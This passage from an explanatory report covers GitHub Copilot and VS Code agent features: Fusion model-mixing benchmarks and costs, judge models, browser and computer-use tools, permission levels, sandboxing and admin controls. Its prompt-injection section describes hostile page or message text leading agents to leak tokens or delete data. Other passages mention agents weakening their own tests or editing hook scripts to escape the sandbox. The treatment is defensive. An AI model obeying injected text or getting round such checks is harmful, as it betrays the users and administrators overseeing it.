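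GitHub refined HydraFusion on these same three benchmarks and reported the best configuration, so the results probably overstate how well it performs. New tasks would be a fairer test. CheckpointBench is internal, so outsiders can't repeat that part of the evaluation. GitHub also used GPT-5.6 Sol as a baseline, but the published table compares HydraFusion only with Opus 5.

The independent tester Artificial Analysis provided a better check on October 28. Its *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) scores Fusion Max at 60 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, at an average cost of $5.59 per task. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 at its highest setting scored 62 at $11.42 per task, and Devin Fusion, a competing system that also combines models, scored 62 at $8.00. Copilot Fusion used 7.2 million tokens per task, about half as many as Claude Code, so it saved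 money by using fewer tokens as well as cheaper models.

Fusion's results varied with the kind of work. It led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 71, but on FrontierCode, which tests changes to repositories, it scored 51 against 56 for Claude Code. The FrontierCode result is more relevant to a team that mostly changes existing code.

Franzen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance*, separates these measurements from two of the companies' own claims. GitHub says Fusion finished the tasks in about 40% less time, but Artificial Analysis published no times in its article. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promoted savings of up to 77%, the largest saving in GitHub's own DeepSWE tests, not an average.

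The DeepSWE figures also show how much the savings depend on the comparison. Thornton recorded these from GitHub's benchmark dashboard on November 3:

| Configuration, cheapest first | Average cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, medium effort | $0.54 | 74.3% |
| Copilot Fusion Standard | $0.61 | 69.2% |
| Copilot Fusion High | $0.87 | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | $4.92 | 74.5% |
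| Copilot Fusion Max | $4.97 | 78.1% |

On this benchmark, Fusion High does slightly better than Opus 5.5 and costs 82% less. It also solves 1.1 percentage points more tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol, or about one of the 113, but costs 61% more. Fusion Standard solves fewer tasks than GPT-6.1 Sol and costs more, so using GPT-6.1 Sol every time would have been better than letting Standard choose the model.

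Moving from High to Max costs another $4.10 per task and solves 2.7 percentage points more of the tasks, or roughly $150 for each additional task solved. That could be worth paying for a hard bug in a payment system, but hardly for routine work. Thornton suggests trying High first, alongside a fixed model.

On November 17, GitHub (2026) made Fusion available on github.com, in Visual Studio and in test versions of GitHub Mobile, and added more models to each effort level. It also reported that Fusion Max had solved 71.2% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points more than both Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Fusion cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2. These are again terminal tasks, the type on which Fusion has always done best.

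By early December, Fusion Max ranked first on version 2.1 of the Coding Agent Index. According to *GitHub Copilot Fusion登顶AI编程智能体榜，任务成本最高降67%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it scored 60, ahead of Google's Antigravity with Gemini 4 Neon at 59 and Claude Code with Fable 5.2 at 58. Its cost had fallen to $4.13 per task, compared with $12.61 for Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Fusion also scored 60 in October, but on version 2.0 of the index, so its rise in rank doesn't show that it got better at coding. Its lower cost is clearer evidence in its favour than its one-point lead.

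### Writing the rules oneself

Model routers, an experimental feature in version 1.147, let users write their own rules for choosing a model. A router is a text file in `~/.agents/model-routers/` that pairs models with descriptions of work. The example in the release notes sends feature work, bug fixes and refactoring to Opus, and quick questions and small chores to GPT-6 Luna.

To use one, the developer sets `chat.copilot.modelRouter.enabled` to true, types `/model-router` in a chat on the Copilot harness and describes the rules in plain language. The finished router appears in the model picker. When the developer sends a request, a model called `gpt-6-luna-decisions` matches it to one of the rules, and VS Code runs the chat on the model named in that rule.

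Users can read and change the router's rules, which they can't do with Fusion. Routing also avoids the cost of a second model's review. But the rules apply to the request as written, and a short request can involve a hard problem. "Why does the date test fail?" sounds like a quick question and could go to GPT-6 Luna, even if answering it requires tracing a time zone error through ten files. The opposite mistake, sending an easy request to Opus 5.5, is expensive because that model costs 40 times as much per token as GPT-6 Luna.

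Developers can also run the experimental on-device version of MAI Code 1.1 Flash, which Microsoft intends for agent tasks, instead of a hosted model. Its speed depends on the computer's processor and memory, which it shares with the editor, the tests and any other agents.

Doing this saves little money. GitHub classes MAI Code 1.1 Flash as a lightweight model, and the hosted version costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. At those prices, an attempt the size of the one in the next example costs about 12 cents. Keeping the model's work on the machine or saving a Copilot allowance for harder tasks may be a better reason.

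### What a comparison costs

Copilot bills tokens at each model's rates and converts the total into AI credits worth one cent each. Each plan includes an allowance of credits, which companies share among their users. When the allowance runs out, users pay for additional credits unless a budget prevents it. Code completion on paid plans doesn't use credits. Some subscribers with older annual plans still pay under the previous system, which counts requests.

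The example below uses GitHub's prices, but **the token counts are made up**. Each attempt at the date repair reads 200,000 new tokens and 2 million cached ones, and writes 30,000. The judge reads 60,000 tokens and writes 5,000. The synthesis reads 150,000 new tokens and 1 million cached ones, and writes 20,000. The calculation assumes that all the work goes through Copilot at the normal context size. It leaves out the charge for storing text in the cache, which would raise the cost in every row somewhat.

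| Step | Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.80 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $1.80 |
| Second attempt | GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| Third attempt | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.90 |
| Judge | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.24 | – | $0.10 | $0.34 |
| Synthesis | Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
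| **Whole comparison** | | | | | **$5.14** |

The comparison uses 514 credits, nearly three times as many as a single attempt with Opus 5.5 (180) and nearly six times as many as one with GPT-6.1 Sol (90). The judge step uses the fewest credits because it reads finished results and doesn't have to explore the project.

The developer's time can cost more than the tokens. At the reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, two extra attempts of 100 lines each take 5 to 10 minutes to read. A judge's recommendation saves that time only if the developer trusts it enough to skip reading the other attempts.

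The average cost of a task in Fusion's cascade is *c* + *g* + *p* × *s*, where *c* is the cost of the cheap attempt, *g* the cost of the judge's check, *s* the cost of the strong model and *p* the share of tasks that escalate. Each escalated task adds the full *s* because the strong model starts again from the beginning. The average is less than *s* only if *p* is below 1 − (*c* + *g*)/*s*. With the same prices of $0.90 for the cheap attempt and $1.80 for the strong one, and an assumed 10 cents for the check, the cascade saves money if fewer than 44% of tasks escalate. A strict judge can escalate so many tasks that the cascade costs more than using the strong model from the start.

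Fusion has no separate fee, but GitHub bills for every model it uses. Users on paid plans had a 30% discount on those costs, due to end on November 30. Without it, the same work costs 43% more in December than in November, so a team's estimate based on Fusion's first month would be too low.

Developers can track their spending in VS Code's Copilot status dashboard, which GitHub (2026) extended in June. The chat also shows how many credits each subagent used. To avoid charges beyond the plan, a user can set a $0 budget and have GitHub stop usage when that limit is reached. Since June, administrators have been able to cap each user's total credits (GitHub, 2026).

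### Can a model judge code?

Compare Models and Fusion's cascade both depend on a model's ability to recognize good code. Suppose each of three attempts independently has a 70% chance of being correct. The chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, but a judge that chooses at random still delivers correct code only 70% of the time. If the judge picks a correct attempt in 80% of the cases where some are right and some wrong, the figure rises to 85%. Different models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

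Models can be unreliable judges of code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models could judge the correctness of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. GPT-4-turbo did best but still frequently misjudged the code, and the smaller models couldn't do the job.

In *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), Jiang, Chen and colleagues asked 26 models to choose the better of two answers to a programming problem, a task closer to the one in Compare Models. Models that reason before answering did much better than those that don't. Choosing between two answers also worked better than scoring each one separately, which supports the side-by-side design. But swapping the order of the answers could change a model's accuracy substantially.

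Models used as judges can also favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared nine model judges with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet systematically scored their own answers higher than the experts' ratings justified, and they also favoured answers from models in the same family. The answers weren't specifically code, so the size of the effect may differ in VS Code.

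Some of a model's preference for its own answers is deserved, because a strong model's answers are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues tested models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where they could check which answer was right. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges. Harmful self-preference appeared mainly when the judge had got the problem wrong itself, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced it.

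The judges in these studies are much weaker than the models Copilot offers now, so today's error rates are probably lower. But the last finding still points to a risk in Compare Models. If Opus 5.5 makes one of the attempts and also judges them, it may miss a mistake in its own repair for the same reason it made the mistake. Using a judge from a model family that made none of the attempts avoids the most obvious form of this problem. HydraFusion's choice of critic had the same aim.

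GitHub's results don't show how much the reviews contribute. Fusion High scores 6.2 points higher on DeepSWE than Standard, but High also uses stronger models. GitHub has not published a comparison of High with and without its judges and critics, which would be needed to isolate their effect.

Tests are a stronger check where they exist. A test runs the code, so the order of the attempts and the name of the model that wrote them don't affect the result. Suppose one repair of the date function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. A judge may well prefer it because the code is short and clear, but it is wrong for 1900, since century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A test that checks whether the function rejects February 29, 1900, catches the mistake every time it runs.

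Tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. A developer comparing three attempts should run the same original tests on all three, in case an agent weakened its own copy. The developer should then discard the attempts that fail and ask the judge to choose among the rest. The judge can assess what the tests don't cover, such as whether the code is readable or whether an agent changed more than it needed to. Thornton does the same with Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems, and requires the repository's own checks to pass no matter how many models agree on a change.

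A synthesized solution needs another full test run, just as merged branches do.

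## Agents that operate browsers and desktop applications

Tests can pass while a page looks wrong. Suppose an agent writes a clearer error message for a sign-up form, and a test confirms that the message is on the page. On a phone-sized screen, the message could still cover the Submit button. Neither the test nor the terminal output would show this, so the agent has to open the page and look at it.

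Other tasks can't be done through code or commands. A developer may need to change a setting in a program that has only windows and buttons, or reproduce a bug that appears only on the screen. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to a similar feature in the Codex app, recommends desktop control when command-line tools and structured connections aren't enough. Suttie would use desktop control to read a dialog in the Azure portal, Microsoft's website for managing cloud systems, or to operate a tool that has no command line.

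VS Code has three tools for this kind of work. They differ most in which of the user's logins the agent can use.

| | Integrated browser | Browser use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent controls | A browser inside VS Code | The user's own Chrome or Edge | Desktop applications on macOS or Windows |
| Logins the agent can use | None in tabs it opens itself; the existing login in a tab the user shares | Existing logins in that browser | Any login already active in an application it controls |
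| Access the user approves | Each shared tab | Sites | Each application |
| Default | On | Off | Off |
| Release label in VS Code | Generally available | Preview | Experimental |

### The integrated browser

In February 2026, Visual Studio Magazine (2026) reported that agents in the test build of version 1.110 had gained native browser access. These browser tools reached the Stable version in March as an experimental feature, according to GitHub (2026). On July 1, GitHub (2026) declared them generally available and turned them on by default in both the editor window and the Agents window.

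The agent can open pages, click, type, drag and respond to dialogs. It can read a page's text, take screenshots and collect console errors, the messages a browser records when a page's code fails. For a long sequence of steps, it can write a short script for Playwright, a library for automating browsers. The VS Code review of the year describes the browser as one that "both you and the agent can see and control". Links to an app running on the user's computer open in it by default, according to Microsoft's *Integrated browser*.

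A tab that the agent opens starts with an empty in-memory session, so it has none of the cookies from the user's other tabs, including those that keep the user signed in to websites. In the Agents window, agents in different sessions can't see each other's tabs.

Microsoft's *Use browser tools with agents* explains that a user can give an agent access to a page that requires a login by opening the page, selecting Share with Agent and confirming. The agent then works in that tab with the user's cookies and login until the user selects the button again. An agent can also ask for access to a tab, but VS Code automatically declines the request in Autopilot mode, so an unattended agent can't get into the user's account pages by asking.

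Developers can also use Comment on Elements to select parts of a page and attach a separate request to each, such as asking the agent to collapse a navigation menu on narrow screens. VS Code sends the agent the HTML and CSS of the selected parts, with a screenshot if the developer wants one. This is often quicker than letting the agent search for a problem the developer has already seen.

### Checking and repairing a sign-up form

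The following example uses a Copilot session with Manual permissions, the level at which VS Code requests approval for actions that the user or a rule hasn't already approved. The app runs on the developer's laptop.

1. The developer asks the agent to show the error message below the email field, test the form at desktop and phone widths, and fix any fault. The agent edits the code. VS Code may stop here for approval if the edit affects a file it treats as sensitive.
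2. The agent asks to run the command that starts the app. The developer approves it once, or for the whole session.
3. The agent opens `localhost:3000` in its own tab. The developer doesn't have to share anything, because the tab contains no login. Ordinary tool approvals still apply, so VS Code may ask before a browser action.
4. The agent enters an invalid address and selects Submit. The message appears and the console shows no errors.
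5. The agent repeats the test at phone width and takes a screenshot. The message covers the Submit button.
6. The agent changes the page's styles and runs both checks again. If it has to restart the app, VS Code asks again unless the developer approved that command for the session.
7. The agent reports what it tested. The developer looks at the screenshots and the changed code before keeping the edits.

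If the form were behind a login, the developer would also have to share a signed-in tab between steps 2 and 3. A form that takes a profile photo would need another approval, since the browser never grants camera access automatically and the agent can't grant it for the user. The same applies to the microphone, location, notifications and reading the clipboard.

The check in step 6 applies only to the version of the form that the agent tested, and a later change could move the message back over the button. Microsoft therefore advises developers to keep automated browser tests in the repository for anything they need to check repeatedly. In the example, the developer could ask the agent to turn its check into a Playwright test that fails whenever the message and the button overlap.

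### Browser use in Chrome or Edge

Version 1.147, released in November, added a way for agents to work in the user's default browser, if that is Google Chrome or Microsoft Edge. According to the release notes, this lets the agent reuse existing logins and work with pages outside VS Code. A developer already signed in to a company's test site in Chrome, for example, wouldn't have to sign in again in the integrated browser.

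Browser use requires GitHub's Copilot extension for the browser, a Copilot harness session on the user's machine, and Node.js version 22 or later. The user turns on `chat.agentHost.browserUse.enabled`, restarts VS Code and enters `/plugin enable browser-use` in a local session. Copilot then asks for access to sites as the task requires. If something doesn't work, the user can run `/browser-use:doctor` to check the setup.

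Microsoft tells users to complete the sign-in and any sensitive steps themselves. For example, the agent could fill the basket in an online shop and stop at the payment page. A developer who needs the agent to see only one signed-in page can share a tab in the integrated browser instead, which gives the agent less access and takes less setup.

### How computer use works

Computer use lets the agent operate other programs on the desktop. GitHub (2026) released it on October 1 in Copilot CLI and the Copilot app, four weeks before announcing it for VS Code at Universe.

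The agent gets a window's accessible content and a picture of the window. Accessible content is the description that applications give to screen readers and similar aids, for example that a button is labeled "Save". The picture helps with anything the description leaves out, such as a chart or a badly placed control. The agent can then click, type, press keys, scroll or drag, and it can read the window again before deciding on its next action.

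GitHub's demonstration video shows Copilot working through an expense report in Safari. GitHub also suggests using it to update a presentation or move information through a desktop program. It recommends telling the agent the result the user wants, which applications to use and any important limits, so "Copy the totals into the report, but don't submit it" is a better request than "do my expenses". VS Code doesn't enforce the limit, which is only an instruction to the model.

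To use the feature in VS Code, according to GitHub and Suttie, the user has to:

1. Open the settings on a Mac or Windows computer and turn on `chat.agentHost.computerUse.enabled`.
2. Restart VS Code.
3. Enter `/computer on` in a Copilot session that runs on that computer.
4. Approve each application the first time Copilot wants to control it.

On a Mac, the user must also grant the Accessibility and Screen Recording permissions, which macOS requires before one program can operate another or capture its windows. In Copilot CLI, `/computer show` shows whether the feature is on, and `/computer off` turns it off.

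VS Code, Copilot CLI and the Copilot app share application approvals on the same computer. A user who chose "always allow" for a spreadsheet program in Copilot CLI in early October may therefore not be asked for approval when an agent in VS Code opens the same program in December. Users can review and reset their list of always-allowed applications, and it makes sense to do so before turning on computer use in another Copilot product.

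Computer use has different release labels in the Copilot app and VS Code. GitHub (2026) described it as a public preview in the Copilot app on October 28, and Suttie found the same label in GitHub's documentation. The VS Code release notes from that day list it as experimental. In early December, Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* still used the experimental label and warned that the feature might change or disappear.

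For some tasks the agent needs to see another program but not control it. Version 1.147 has an experimental option for this, `chat.appWindowScreenshots.enabled`. For example, a developer can choose Screenshot App Window, pick a phone simulator, and draw an arrow to a misplaced button before sending the picture. The agent can then correct the code without needing permission to click anything in the simulator.

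### Prompt injection

A language model receives the user's instructions and the material it works on as text in the same prompt. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where an agent will read it, hoping the model will treat it as an instruction. For instance, if a developer asks an agent to summarize customer comments, one comment might contain instructions for AI agents to do something else. The attacker needs access only to a page, document or message that the agent will open, not to the developer's computer.

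A successful prompt injection attack in VS Code can expose confidential files or GitHub tokens, which are access keys to a user's account, or run code without the user's explicit consent, according to GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*. Coding agents faced this risk before they had browsers, because a bug report or a downloaded library can also contain hostile text. With a browser, an agent reads more text from strangers.

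A deceived agent can do more harm in a signed-in browser because it acts with the user's accounts. In the user's own Chrome, it may be able to read the user's email or delete their cloud database if the user has approved those sites. It can't do either through their websites in an isolated tab, because the tab isn't signed in to them. An approved site can still contain untrustworthy content, since anyone can send a message to the user's email inbox.

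Isolation protects the logins in the browser but not the rest of the computer. An agent that reads a malicious page in an isolated tab can still use the terminal and the project's files. If instructions on the page lead it to run a harmful command, the remaining protection is the approval prompt or a sandbox, which restricts what the command can reach. A developer who has turned on automatic approval may have only the sandbox.

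Approval for computer use is broader than for the browser tools. GitHub describes permission to control an application but doesn't mention separate permission for each website or document inside it. Approving Safari for an expense report could therefore give the agent access to every site where the user is signed in on that browser. The sandbox doesn't cover every tool, and desktop tools can act outside the project. Microsoft advises users to read each application access request and to keep sensitive information out of other windows.

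The user also has to check what an agent does with a page after reading it. Copilot has a simpler tool that downloads a page's text without opening a browser. Approving an address for this tool lets Copilot contact the site, but the user gets no second prompt to review the text before the model uses it. The Local harness has separate controls for the request and the response, so users will lose that second check when Microsoft removes the harness in February. Microsoft advises users to treat text from a page as data and never to approve an unrelated action just because of instructions on the page.

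Microsoft (2025) described more automatic defences for a different product, the Copilot agent in the Edge browser. Edge blocks sites Microsoft has identified as scams or sources of malware, and the agent can't bypass the block. The software marks text from websites as untrusted and uses the Azure Prompt Shields service to check it for malicious content. In Strict Mode, the user approves every site. Some of these measures were still in testing in October 2025. GitHub's announcements of the VS Code browser tools and of computer use describe isolation, approvals and administrator controls, but no comparable scan of what the agent reads.

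Those announcements also give no figures for how often attacks succeed, so users can't tell how well the safeguards work. A useful test would count attacks in which the agent completes the harmful action separately from those in which it only begins to follow the attacker's text. It would also report results with and without approval prompts, because a person who reads every prompt may stop an attack that works on the model. Finally, it would count the legitimate tasks that the defences block, since users tend to switch off a tool that constantly interrupts them.

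Even a low attack success rate can add up. If each attack had a hypothetical 1% chance of success and attempts were independent, an agent that encountered 100 attacks would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of falling for at least one. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it. A low average rate is therefore not very reassuring when an agent has access to a bank account or a production system.

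Damage outside the project is also harder to repair than a bad edit to a file. Suttie worries about a model clicking Delete in the wrong place, which could happen without any attack. If an agent does something unexpected, Microsoft advises stopping the active request, then checking which actions went through and using the affected service's recovery tools. If the agent may have exposed a password or key, the user has to replace it at the service that issued it.

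### Switching computer use off

An organization can disable computer use through enterprise-managed settings, the rules that administrators apply to Copilot on employees' computers. According to Suttie's summary of GitHub's documentation, employees can't override this by turning on the local setting. He wants administrators to decide deliberately whether to allow computer use, before a developer makes that decision for the team.

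Administrators look up the relevant key in GitHub's reference for managed settings and check that VS Code supports it. After applying the setting, they can run `Developer: Policy Diagnostics` to see which value has reached a computer. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* warns that the presence of a value doesn't prove that every harness enforces it, and recommends trying a harmless action that the policy should block. For this setting, an administrator could enter `/computer on` and ask Copilot to open a calculator.

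The integrated browser has a separate policy, `BrowserChatTools`, and setting it to false removes the agent's browser tools. Companies that want to keep the tools can restrict the integrated browser to certain domains. If a domain is on both the allowed and the denied list, VS Code blocks it. Developers have to restart VS Code before new browser sessions use a changed list.

These browser controls don't replace the off switch for computer use. According to Microsoft's guide, the domain lists apply to the integrated browser and, under certain conditions, to Copilot's page-download tool. The guide doesn't say they also apply to the user's own Chrome or Edge, or to a browser that the agent operates as a desktop application. An administrator who relies on a domain list should test each of these routes with a harmless blocked site, and disable browser use and computer use where the list has no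 effect.

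## Connectors, plugins and limits on what agents may do

An agent that needs a Slack message can look for it in a browser or call a tool that gets it from Slack directly. Calling the tool is faster and doesn't depend on where the buttons are, but someone first has to connect it and decide what the agent may do with it.

Some additions to an agent only give the model text to read, while others run programs:

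| Addition | What it is | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text that the harness puts in the prompt, such as a team's coding rules | Influence the model |
| Skill | Reusable instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with scripts | Influence the model and run its scripts |
| Hook | A command that the harness runs at a set point, such as before a tool call | Run code and block a tool call |
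| MCP server | A program that offers the agent tools through MCP | Read or change whatever its tools can reach |
| Plugin | An installable package of skills, MCP servers and other additions | Everything its contents can do |
| Copilot connector | An MCP server for an outside service that GitHub has checked | Use the service with the access the user grants |

If a team wants to stop its agents from pushing unreviewed code to the main branch, writing this rule in the instructions makes a push less likely but can't prevent one. Microsoft warns that instructions guide the model but don't enforce anything. A hook can inspect each command and refuse `git push`. But if the hook times out, the Copilot harness doesn't treat that as a refusal, even when an administrator set the hook, according to Microsoft's guide for administrators. Administrators' hooks also run outside the sandbox, so if one used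 a script stored in the project, an agent could edit the script to run its own code outside the sandbox.

Plugins save users from installing related parts one by one. For example, a plugin could combine a skill that explains how a team deploys its software with the MCP server that carries out the steps. Developers who published a plugin for several agents used to repeat some of the work. In August 2026, GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced support for an open standard that lets them build a plugin once. GitHub had published the standard with AWS, Anysphere, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel, and Google joined as a core maintainer.

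Since version 1.147, an MCP server can supply skills, which are instructions for the agent, as well as tools. This is on by default, but VS Code asks the user for permission the first time a server offers skills. Users who want only the server's tools can refuse, or turn off `chat.agentHost.mcpSkills.enabled`.

### The marketplace and the connectors

At Universe, GitHub presented a single marketplace for skills, MCP servers and plugins. Users open it from the Customizations page in the Agents window or with the command `Chat: Open Customizations`. According to Suttie, the marketplace is in preview and on by default.

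Copilot connectors, also in preview, give agents access to services such as Slack, Notion and Microsoft Learn, Microsoft's documentation and training site. To set one up in VS Code, the user opens Customizations, finds the service on the Browse page, selects Connect and authorizes the access. The connection belongs to the user's account, so it is also available in other Copilot clients. An MCP server that a developer defines in a project's `.vscode/mcp.json` file belongs only to that project, and it can start without a separate prompt once the user has marked the folder as trusted.

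Connectors are available on all Copilot plans but work only with the Copilot harness. A developer who connects Notion and then starts a Claude session can't use the connector there.

VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* treats authorizing a connector to access a service and approving each tool call as separate decisions. After a user connects a project tracker, for example, the session's permission settings still determine whether the agent must ask before closing a ticket. GitHub checks the server but not the content that comes through it, so a Slack message can still contain a prompt injection.

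On December 3, GitHub added connectors for 17 services, including Azure DevOps, Trello and Todoist, to the more than 30 it already had. oaoage's *GitHub Copilot* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists the conditions for using them. For example, Azure DevOps needs a Microsoft Entra ID account, and a Cypress Cloud administrator has to enable that service's connection. Companies that approve MCP servers individually must also add each new connector to their list.

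### How the permission levels changed in 2026

The permission level determines when an agent has to stop and ask the user. In spring 2026 the chat's permission picker had three levels, described in VS Code's *Explore Agentic Development*. With Default approvals, Copilot asked for confirmation where the user's settings required it. With Bypass Approvals, it approved all its own tool calls and retried after errors, but still stopped to ask the user when it needed a decision. Autopilot, then in preview, also answered those questions itself.

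Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026) describes a March test of Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. The agent's task was to research the Azure MCP Server and to ask which repository to link if it found several. Both levels let the agent write files and run commands without asking. The only difference in the test was that the agent stopped for an answer about the repositories under Bypass Approvals but not under Autopilot.

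In June, Microsoft enabled Autopilot by default, so users could select it without first turning on a setting. New sessions still started with Default approvals.

Assisted permissions followed on July 22, in version 1.130. A language model reviews each tool call, allows those it classifies as low-risk and leaves the rest for the user to approve. At first, users had to turn on `chat.assistedPermissions.enabled`, and this permission level worked only for agents on the Agent Host, according to VS Code.

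The names have since changed. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* gives the current ones for Copilot sessions:

| Current name | What happens | Closest earlier equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual permissions (the default) | The user confirms any action that settings, saved approvals or the harness haven't already allowed | Default approvals |
| Assisted permissions | The user confirms what the reviewing model doesn't approve | None before July |
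| Allow all | The agent runs every tool call without asking | Bypass Approvals |
| Autopilot | The agent keeps working until it decides the task is complete | Autopilot, now a mode in a separate menu |

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Autopilot approves tool calls automatically. The security guide describes Autopilot as separate from the permission level and as controlling only whether the agent keeps working, while the approvals page lists automatic approval of all tools among Autopilot's effects. Until Microsoft resolves this, it is safer for users to assume that an agent in Autopilot won't ask before it acts.

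Sessions in a worktree always use Allow all, so a developer who runs parallel agents in separate worktrees loses the usual confirmation prompts in all of them.

### What happens to `git push`

Suppose an agent on the Copilot harness has repaired the date function and wants to run `git push origin fix-dates`, which would upload its branch to GitHub. VS Code and GitHub describe the checks on separate pages. Together, the pages give this order:

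1. **Managed rules.** An administrator can set rules that deny a command, require a person to approve it, or allow it. A `deny` rule takes precedence over an `ask` rule, which takes precedence over an `allow` rule. If `git push` matches a `deny` rule, the command never runs. If it matches an `ask` rule, the user has to approve this particular push. Allow all, a hook or an earlier "always allow" can't replace that approval, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*.
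2. **The harness's own decision.** Without a managed rule that settles the matter, the Copilot harness can approve read-only commands and commands that will run in a sandbox. A push isn't read-only, but it may qualify if the sandbox is on.
3. **The permission level.** With Manual permissions, VS Code applies the user's terminal rules and saved approvals, and asks if they don't allow the command. With Assisted permissions, the reviewing model decides whether to ask. With Allow all, the push goes ahead.
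4. **The terminal sandbox.** If the sandbox is on, it restricts the files and network addresses that the command can reach while it runs, whoever approved it.

Because of the harness's decision in step 2, turning on the sandbox can remove a confirmation that a developer wanted to keep. A developer might set `git push` to `false` in the terminal rules so that VS Code always asks before pushing. With the sandbox on, the harness can approve the push before it reads that rule, and then no prompt appears. The sandbox may not stop the push either. GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*, which covers the Copilot app, says the default policy permits pushing a branch and creating a pull request.

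A terminal rule set to `false` requires approval for a command but doesn't block it, and one approval can cover more than the user intends. If VS Code offers `git push` as a command prefix and the user selects Always Allow instead of Allow Once, later pushes with other arguments run without further approval. These can include `git push --force`, which can overwrite colleagues' commits on GitHub.

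Version 1.147 added a setting that lets users give the Assisted permissions reviewer their own guidance. One of Microsoft's examples is to ask before pushing to a remote repository. This guidance overrides the reviewer's standard instructions but not the company's rules or the sandbox. The reviewer also considers who made the request, so it may now ask about a push in a session that an automation started, where it didn't before. If the user has told the agent not to push, that answer can block an action that an earlier answer allowed. The reviewer is a language model, so it can still misjudge a command.

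Only the managed `ask` rule guarantees that a person approves every matching push, and the administrator has to write it carefully. The rule `Shell(git push *)` covers commands that begin with `git push`. Since version 1.147, administrators can also use regular expressions to cover several commands in one rule. Microsoft's example, `/^git\s+(push|pull)\b/`, matches both pushes and pulls, but it doesn't match `git -C ../site push`, which pushes from another folder.

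By default, such a command would still need approval, because once an administrator has set any permission rule, commands that match no rule need approval too. This is safer but can produce many new prompts, so a company that adds one rule for `git push` will probably also want to allow routine commands such as `npm test`.

### What the sandbox covers

The sandbox uses the operating system to restrict a program, so it still works when a user has stopped reading the prompts. In June, GitHub released a public preview of local sandboxes built on Microsoft's MXC technology, which it said focused on shell commands. On October 7, *Visual Studio Code 1.141* listed terminal sandboxing for Windows, macOS and Linux among its highlights. The feature is still in preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

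The restrictions cover commands and any programs those commands start, and users can extend the restrictions to local MCP servers and language servers. Copilot's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside the sandbox, with their own permission checks. *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, a post on a personal blog, explains that in Copilot CLI these tools run inside the CLI program, so the operating system can't restrict them separately. The tools follow the sandbox policy only as far as their own code enforces it. The post also repeats a warning that MXC is "not a security boundary yet".

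Network access from the sandbox is open by default, so a deceived agent could run a command that sends the project's source code to a stranger's server unless someone has limited the permitted addresses. Git and other developer tools may also have saved logins that a sandboxed command can use. Microsoft advises users to enter `/sandbox policy` in a Copilot session to see the restrictions in effect.

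To use the sandbox, Windows users need a recent version of Windows 11 with a particular update, and Linux users need the helper programs Bubblewrap and slirp4netns, according to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*.

A sandbox that blocks too much encourages people to run commands outside it. Version 1.147 therefore added an option to grant access to a single blocked file or folder for the session, the workspace or the user, after which Copilot retries the command inside the sandbox. For example, if the date test fails because it can't read a folder of sample files, the developer can allow access to that folder and keep the other restrictions.

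### Controls for administrators

GitHub's Universe entry has a section headed "Strengthen existing plugin and marketplace controls", and such controls did exist before Universe. Companies have been able to block automatic approval since June 2026, when GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026) announced the first permission control of this kind. VS Code gained controls for managing plugin marketplaces in March, according to CoCalc's *GitHub Copilot Chat in VS Code*, a copy of Microsoft's changelog.

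The simplest control is the **Editor preview features** policy on GitHub. On Business and Enterprise plans, turning it off disables both the new marketplace and the connectors, and developers can't turn them back on in their own settings. It is a blunt tool, since it also prevents developers from sharing their machines as GitHub environments. A company that wants some of these features needs managed settings or VS Code's device policies, which are more specific:

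| Aim | Control | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Require or block a particular plugin | `enabledPlugins` | It can't suggest a plugin that users remain free to turn off |
| Offer the company's own marketplace | `extraKnownMarketplaces` | It doesn't close other marketplaces |
| Allow plugins only from approved marketplaces | `strictKnownMarketplaces` | It also turns off the built-in marketplaces |
| Hide the new Browse page | `ChatCustomizationMarketplace` | Users can still find marketplaces through the older pages |
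| Allow only approved MCP servers | `allowedMcpServers` | A rule that checks only the server's name doesn't verify which program runs |
| Turn off Allow all | `disableBypassPermissionsMode` | Users can still choose Assisted permissions unless another setting blocks it |

Approving a marketplace doesn't cover skills and MCP servers that users add by hand. In November, GitHub introduced a setting that makes Copilot accept skills, agents, hooks, MCP servers and extensions only through plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. Combined with a list of approved marketplaces, the setting gives a company one place to review additions. With it on, developers can no longer try a colleague's skill by copying a file into their project.

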